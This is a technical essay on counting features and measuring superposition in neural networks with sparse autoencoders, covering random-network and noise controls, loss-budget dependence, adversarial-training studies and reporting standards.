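If a count measures what a network has learned, it should change when researchers replace the trained weights with random ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models with trained and random weights. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 latents per dimension, and a total of 32 latents were active on each token. In many settings, the reconstruction and interpretability scores were similar for trained and random networks. For the smaller models, interpretability scores were lower with random weights.

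Latents from networks with random weights tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those from the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. Scores averaged over a dictionary did not show this difference, and a count would not either.

A high count for a random network isn't necessarily a mistake. Even a random embedding gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction, and there are far more tokens than dimensions. Later layers can preserve this arrangement. Suppose an activation vector is x = Vz + noise, where the columns of V are feature directions and z is a sparse list of feature values. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

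Wx = (WV)z + W·noise.

The same sparse values now multiply new directions, and there are as many directions as before. The layer has more features than dimensions, but the structure comes from the input.

Random networks may also add apparent structure of their own. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small untrained network and compared how sparsely SAEs could describe its inputs and outputs. Sparse inputs were much easier to describe than Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. The difference was much smaller for the network's outputs, which suggests that they look fairly sparse whatever the input. Heap and colleagues do not establish which mechanism dominates in random transformers.

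Training makes a clearer difference when the features are known and hard to read from the input. In a test reported by Shi and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues used SAE latents from networks that process chess moves to predict properties of the board. The best SAEs for the trained network scored 0.85 on rebuilding the board, compared with 0.01 for a random network. Such a test can show that latents reflect learning, but it covers only a list of named properties and doesn't give the total number of features.

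### Why a wide dictionary can compress noise

Gaussian noise has no discrete features, but a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can still shorten its description, because the choice of active latents carries information. Choosing 20 active latents out of 100 can convey about 69 bits, while choosing 20 out of 3,200 can convey about 172. The encoder can use the additional choices to approximate the vector more closely.

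By Shannon's formula, an ideal code needs 80 bits to describe 67 per cent of the variance of Gaussian noise in 100 dimensions. The choice of latents alone provides 172 bits, more than twice that. An SAE's encoder is far from ideal, but this helps explain how BatchTopK could capture 67 per cent of the variance while recovering almost none of the true directions.

In *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression* (2012), Venkataramanan, Joseph and Tatikonda proved a stronger result. They fill a dictionary with random directions, divide it into sections and describe each vector as an equally weighted sum of one direction from each section. As the number of dimensions grows, this code reaches Shannon's limit for Gaussian noise, the shortest description any code can achieve at a given error. Their proof covers errors of up to about 20 per cent of the variance, and *The Rate-Distortion Function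 and Excess-Distortion Exponent of Sparse Regression Codes* (2014) extends it to all error levels. In the 2012 construction, the number of directions eventually exceeds the cube of the number of dimensions.

A dictionary of d perpendicular directions can't reach this limit if the code describes each value separately. When the error is small, rounding the values one at a time takes about a quarter of a bit per dimension more than the limit. In 768 dimensions, a wide dictionary could therefore save up to about 196 bits per vector on pure noise. In the earlier estimate for GPT-2 small, the eight dictionaries' description lengths differed by at most 77 bits. This comparison doesn't show that noise produced the minimum at 49,152 latents, because Venkataramanan and colleagues' encoder searches every possible combination, which no SAE does. But a minimum at a width greater than d is not by itself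 evidence of superposition.

*Sparse Linear Representation* (2009) shows that every signal is essentially sparse given a large enough dictionary, so the existence of a sparse description is not useful evidence of structure in a network's activations. Better evidence is how much more easily the real activations compress than comparable noise.

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, estimated the number of active features in small language models from the loss of a sparse code, adjusted for the scale of the activations. On artificial data, the estimate was accurate up to about 20 active features. The token embeddings of every model they tested were much sparser than standard Gaussian noise. This supports the assumption that activations are sparse sums, but it doesn't show how many features there are. Deng and colleagues warn that sparse data with far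 more features than dimensions starts to look Gaussian, so this comparison with noise could miss heavy superposition.

Standard Gaussian noise is a weak control because its variance is the same in every direction. Real activations often have most of their variance in a few directions, which makes them easier to compress even if they have no sparse features. For Gaussian data in 100 dimensions, with an allowed error of 10 per cent of the variance, an ideal code takes about 166 bits if the variance is spread evenly and about 39 if ten dimensions hold 90 per cent of it.

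A fairer control would be Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the activations. Heap and colleagues matched only the mean and standard deviation. If the best width for the covariance-matched noise were also well above d, only the difference between that width and the best width for the activations could count as evidence for sparse features. Even that difference could come from curved structures, which many latents can cover, rather than from separate features.

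### What a useful description can support

Supporters of description length can reply that a compressed description doesn't have to use the network's own units to be useful. *Position* (2025) defends SAEs as a way to discover unknown concepts. A latent that leads a researcher to an unexpected property of the text is useful if the property holds up on new data, even if another SAE would have divided the activations differently.

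This reply supports claims that a dictionary describes particular activations on particular text within a stated error and number of bits. It also supports claims that one description is shorter than another under the same code, or that a latent predicts some property of new inputs. But a dictionary can be useful for discovery without being useful for other tasks. Shi and colleagues report a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues in which classifiers built on SAE latents did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression at detecting known properties, including when data were scarce or labels were wrong.

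The reply doesn't establish that the number of latents in a useful dictionary equals the number of features in the network. A dictionary can be short and informative even if it leaves out or merges many of the layer's features. To claim that the network uses a particular latent's direction, a researcher has to change the activation along that direction and check that the output changes as predicted, as in Makelov and colleagues' test.

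## Which claims about superposition survive a change of resolution

Some claims about superposition don't require knowing how many features a network has. To show that a layer has superposition, a researcher only needs evidence that it has more features than its d dimensions. Estimates of features per dimension, comparisons between two networks, and claims about how fast the count grows each depend on a different part of the curve of feature count against allowed error.

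### Whether a layer has superposition at all

In a layer with d = 768 coordinates, 769 recoverable features would be enough for superposition. The budgeted count N(ε, k) never falls as the loss budget ε tightens, so a count above d at one budget stays above d at every tighter one. But the count can also exceed d for noise, so the researcher has to run the same procedure on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the layer's activations. If the layer holds sparse features, a dictionary should meet the budget with far fewer latents for the activations than for the noise.

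Shi and colleagues' packing degree changes in the opposite direction, because fewer features pass a stricter tolerance. With a ReLU decoder, their example of two features sharing one coordinate, each present 5 per cent of the time, has a packing degree of 2 at a tolerance of 10 per cent but 0 at 1 per cent. Evidence of superposition from a dictionary's size therefore still holds at tighter budgets, while evidence from reading back known features still holds at looser ones.

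### When a single number would be justified

A figure for features per dimension would survive a change of budget if the count stayed nearly level. Suppose a layer had exactly M equally important features and little else. If the features did not overlap, a dictionary that omitted a share ε of them would leave about the same share of the variance unexplained, so the count at a budget of ε would be about M(1 − ε). Tightening the budget from 20 to 5 per cent would then raise the count by only 19 per cent. In Gao and colleagues' results for GPT-4, by contrast, tightening it from 35 to 30 per cent at L0 = 32 multiplied the implied count by about 12. A figure from results like these holds only at the budget and L0 used to measure it.

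At least one count of a different kind stays roughly constant as the number of allowed components changes. Shi and colleagues describe a method by Bushnaq and colleagues that splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simple components, only a few of which matter on any one input. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters. Their main run allowed 38,912 components, and they repeated it with half, twice and four times as many. The number of live components stayed between roughly 6,500 and 7,000. For comparison, they also trained transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict the output of part of the network from that part's input. The number of live latents in the transcoders grew with the size of the dictionary.

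Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the stability to a strict requirement that removing any combination of the components marked unimportant for an input should leave the output intact. A deliberate search found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically, so the trained decomposition only partly meets this requirement. The components are pieces of computation spread over the whole network, so dividing their number by one layer's d would not give features per dimension. Still, the result suggests that a count need not grow with the size of the tool.

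### A comparison that reverses

Which of two networks has more features can depend on the loss budget, although comparing them seems safer than counting the features of one, since some errors affect both counts equally. In this invented example, both networks have 1,000 coordinates at the layer studied. To leave a share δ of the variance unexplained, network A needs 1,000/δ latents and network B needs 3,000/√δ.

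| Distortion δ | Latents, A | Latents, B | Per dimension, A | Per dimension, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5,000 | 6,700 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 1/9 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 20,000 | 13,400 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 30,000 | 100 | 30 |

A researcher who allows 20 per cent distortion finds more superposition in B than in A, while one who allows 5 per cent finds the reverse. Both are correct, because the curves cross between those two levels. Setting 1,000/δ = 3,000/√δ gives √δ = 1/3, so they cross at δ = 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

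Comparing distortion at a fixed dictionary width has the same problem, because the ranking depends on the width chosen. A has the lower distortion with 6,000 latents (0.17 against 0.25), but B does with 12,000 (0.06 against 0.08).

The comparison holds only if the order is the same at every budget in the range considered. A researcher can say that B has more features for budgets between 0.15 and 0.30, but if the range includes 1/9, they can say only that the order changes within it.

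A trained dictionary gives only an upper bound on the number of latents needed to meet the loss budget. To show that A needs more latents than B, a researcher has to find a width at which B meets the budget and A does not, and then argue that A would still fail with better training.

### How fast the count grows

On logarithmic axes, the two invented curves are straight lines with slopes of −1 and −1/2. Halving the distortion doubles A's count and multiplies B's by about 1.4, at any starting point. A's count therefore grows proportionally faster at every budget, even where B's count is larger. This would still be true if every latent in both dictionaries split in two, because multiplying a count by a constant does not change the slope. The whole curve, or at least its slope, describes the networks better than a single point does.

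Measured curves are rarely so straight. In Gao and colleagues' fit for GPT-4 at L0 = 32, the count grows faster as the budget approaches the error floor of about 0.20. Cutting the budget by 1 per cent raises the count by about 16 per cent at a budget of 0.35, 20 per cent at 0.30 and 37 per cent at 0.25. A reported growth rate therefore needs either a stated range of budgets and L0, or separate values for the exponent and the floor. The fit has three unknowns, so it requires dictionaries of at least three widths, and more to check the formula.

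Because noise and curved surfaces also affect the slope, fast growth does not by itself mean that the layer stores many rare features.

### Adversarial training

Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, provides a real comparison to test. Superposition may explain why such small changes work. An attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with a target feature, and the interference adds up. If fifty features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the target and are activated at a strength of 0.05, each shifts the target's readout by only 0.005, but together they shift it by 0.25.

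Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks as the number of features per dimension rose, but they hesitated to apply superposition as an explanation for vulnerability in real networks. If the explanation is right, adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to fool it, should reduce superposition.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, report that adversarial training lowered the Frobenius count of toy models at a given sparsity. They first trained 30 models with 100 features in 20 dimensions, varying how often the features were present. They then trained matching models on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, where the attack could change an input by up to 10 per cent of its length. In the pair of models they inspected most closely, the average interference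 between features was about twice as high without adversarial training.

Gorton and Lewis's printed formula divides the Frobenius sum by n, their symbol for the 100 features, but features per dimension requires dividing by the 20 hidden units. If they calculated their figures this way, every figure is five times too small, but the comparisons between them still hold. A more serious concern is that the Frobenius sum also falls if the network shortens its feature directions without dropping any. They found that the geometry of the directions stayed very similar after adversarial training, so shorter directions may explain part of the decrease.

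For a real network, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18, an image classifier. Other researchers had trained versions of it on the ImageNet photographs against attacks of size 0, 1, 3 and 5. Gorton and Lewis trained top-k SAEs on these versions, with eight latents per dimension and 8, 16 or 32 latents active at a time. Networks trained against stronger attacks gave lower reconstruction error at each level of sparsity. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition, because a layer with more features should be harder to reconstruct, and say they have no other hypothesis for the lower error.

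Adversarial training may instead concentrate the variance in fewer directions. Suppose 32 fixed directions hold 50 per cent of the variance in one layer and 80 per cent in another. A dictionary with two latents per direction, one for each sign, never needs more than 32 active latents. It leaves 50 per cent of the variance unexplained in the first layer and 20 per cent in the second, although neither layer has any superposition. Gorton and Lewis standardized the activations before training the SAEs, but rescaling coordinates does not remove correlations between them. They also used only one SAE width, so they compared the networks at one point on each curve, and the order could change with a wider dictionary.

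Bereska and colleagues measured effective features instead and found no uniform trend. They trained several types of network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The classification tasks had 2, 3, 5 or 10 classes, and the attack strengths included 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Each SAE had four latents per neuron and an L1 coefficient of 0.1.

| Setting | Change in effective features with adversarial training |
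|---|---|
| Two classes | Rise, up to double |
| Three classes | Rise under mild attacks, then fall below the starting level |
| Ten classes | Fall, by up to 60 per cent |
| One hidden layer of 8 units | Fall |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | Rise, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Fall, by up to half |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Rise, up to fourfold |

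They conclude that whether a network gains or loses features depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one with little to spare drops some.

### How far the measures explain the disagreement

The two SAE measures can move in opposite directions on the same layer. In an invented example, a layer has 40 coordinates and perpendicular feature directions. Before adversarial training, each input activates four of 20 equally common features. Afterwards, each input activates one of 40. The number of effective features rises from 20 to 40. An SAE with 320 latents, only one of which may be active at a time, can reconstruct the new activations exactly but not the old ones, because those come in 4,845 combinations. Superposition therefore appears to increase when measured by effective features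 and to decrease when measured by reconstruction error, although the layer has none at either time.

The width of Bereska and colleagues' SAEs also limits what a rise in the feature count can mean. The SAEs had four latents per neuron, and the number of effective features cannot exceed the number of latents. A layer whose count rose fourfold must therefore have started with at most one effective feature per neuron, which is no superposition by their measure. The increase shows that the SAE's latents came to share the activation more evenly, not that a heavily superposed layer took on more features.

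Bereska and colleagues' data may also have contributed. They evaluated each network on ordinary inputs and on attacks of the strength it had trained against, then pooled both sets of results to estimate the trend. Networks trained against stronger attacks were therefore also measured on stronger attacks. Gorton and Lewis found that attacks alone can change how many latents are active. In the last stage of ResNet18, an average of 126 latents were active on ordinary images, 128 on images altered by a one-step attack, and 351 on images altered by a multi-step attack. Bereska and colleagues report that the gap between ordinary and attacked inputs was sometimes negligible and sometimes substantial, so pooling probably matters in only some of their settings.

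Another possible cause is activation scale, which changes the effect of an L1 coefficient. Gorton and Lewis standardized each network's activations separately, while Bereska and colleagues list no rescaling among their SAE settings.

The choice of measure can't explain all the variation, because Bereska and colleagues found both rises and falls with a single measure. Some of the variation comes from the networks and tasks, or from their effect on activation scale. Their explanation also predicts what Gorton and Lewis found, since ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, and the toy models, with five features per dimension, would both count as demanding. The two papers may therefore disagree only on the general claim that adversarial training reduces superposition.

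Neither study applied both measures to the same networks. A fair test would apply both, using the same ordinary images and activations scaled the same way, at several widths and several values of L0. If the networks' ranking stayed the same throughout, the comparison would survive a change of resolution.

Shi and colleagues conclude more narrowly that controlled examples link overlapping directions to vulnerability, but that nobody knows how much this mechanism matters in deep networks generally. In one such example, Stevinson and colleagues studied a linear bottleneck followed by a classifier, in which the class directions are visible in the weights. Effective attacks pointed almost exactly in the directions predicted from the overlaps between classes, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. When the bottleneck was wide enough to give every class its own dimension, the directions became perpendicular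 and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The result did not require choosing a dictionary, but widening the bottleneck changed the network's capacity as well as the overlap.

### Measures that need no dictionary

The output layer of a language model offers a similar shortcut. It has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and the model scores a token by comparing its row with the final activation vector. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) treat each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction. They examined OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with about 70 million to 72 billion parameters.

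No row in any of these models had zero length, and the vocabularies were much larger than d. GPT-2 small, for instance, has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, or about 65 tokens per dimension. That many directions cannot all be perpendicular. If tokens count as features, this is good evidence of superposition in the output layer, and it doesn't involve L0, a loss budget or SAE training.

A non-zero row doesn't guarantee that the model can use the token. If a token's row is the average of several other tokens' rows, its score is always the average of their scores, so the model can never rank it above all of them. Showing that the features are recoverable requires a separate test of the readout.

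Liu and colleagues also averaged the squared cosine between pairs of rows. It was roughly 1/d, although the data were noisy and they did not fit a line. This average reveals very little about the number of features. For n directions of equal length in d dimensions, it cannot be lower than

(n − d) / (d(n − 1)),

which approaches 1/d as n grows, and random directions give 1/d on average for any n. In 768 dimensions, increasing n from 5,000 to 50,000 raises the minimum by only about 16 per cent. An average near 1/d is therefore consistent with a wide range of counts. It is also what untrained random rows would give, so it cannot show that training arranged the directions. For their toy models, Liu and colleagues did make a comparison with random vectors, and the overlaps between well-represented features were mostly more uniform than chance would produce.

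In the toy models, when all features were represented and their frequencies did not differ too sharply, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, as the overlaps did. In the language models, the part of the loss that depended on size fell as d to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. These results support a claim about how superposition may affect performance as models grow, and they do not require counting features. But Shi and colleagues caution that the measurements cover only the output layer and that a matching exponent does not establish the mechanism.

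The output layer also cannot replace a dictionary for comparing networks. GPT-2 XL has about 31 tokens per dimension, less than half the ratio of GPT-2 small, only because it has more dimensions (1,600) for the same vocabulary. A different tokenizer would change the ratio too, and the ratio excludes properties that are not tokens, such as the topic of a paragraph. Intermediate layers, where most interpretability research takes place, have no ready-made list of directions to inspect.

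### What a features-per-dimension figure must state

A reader can check a figure only if the paper specifies how it was obtained. Even the number of dimensions can be unclear. Gorton and Lewis list widths of 256 to 2,048 for the four stages of ResNet18, but the standard version of that network has a quarter as many channels at each stage. The count also depends on the choice of inputs, as the rise from 126 to 351 active latents shows.

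The table lists the necessary details and gives them for the earlier estimate that 64 latents per dimension give the shortest description for GPT-2 small.

| Detail | GPT-2 small estimate |
|---|---|
| Site | Layer 8, with 768 coordinates |
| Data | The SAEs' 300 million training tokens |
| Distortion measure and budget | Squared error of 1.21, with no fixed budget because the code also records the error |
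| Sparsity | L0 of 42.4 |
| Code | 7 bits per active value, each latent described separately, remaining error treated as Gaussian noise |
| Unit | Single directions |
| Null comparison | None |

Researchers should also list the amount of training and the widths they tried, which here were eight, from 1 to 128 latents per dimension.

The missing null comparison is the most serious gap. Without it, the figure of 64 describes only the best of eight dictionaries under one code and cannot show that the layer has superposition at all.
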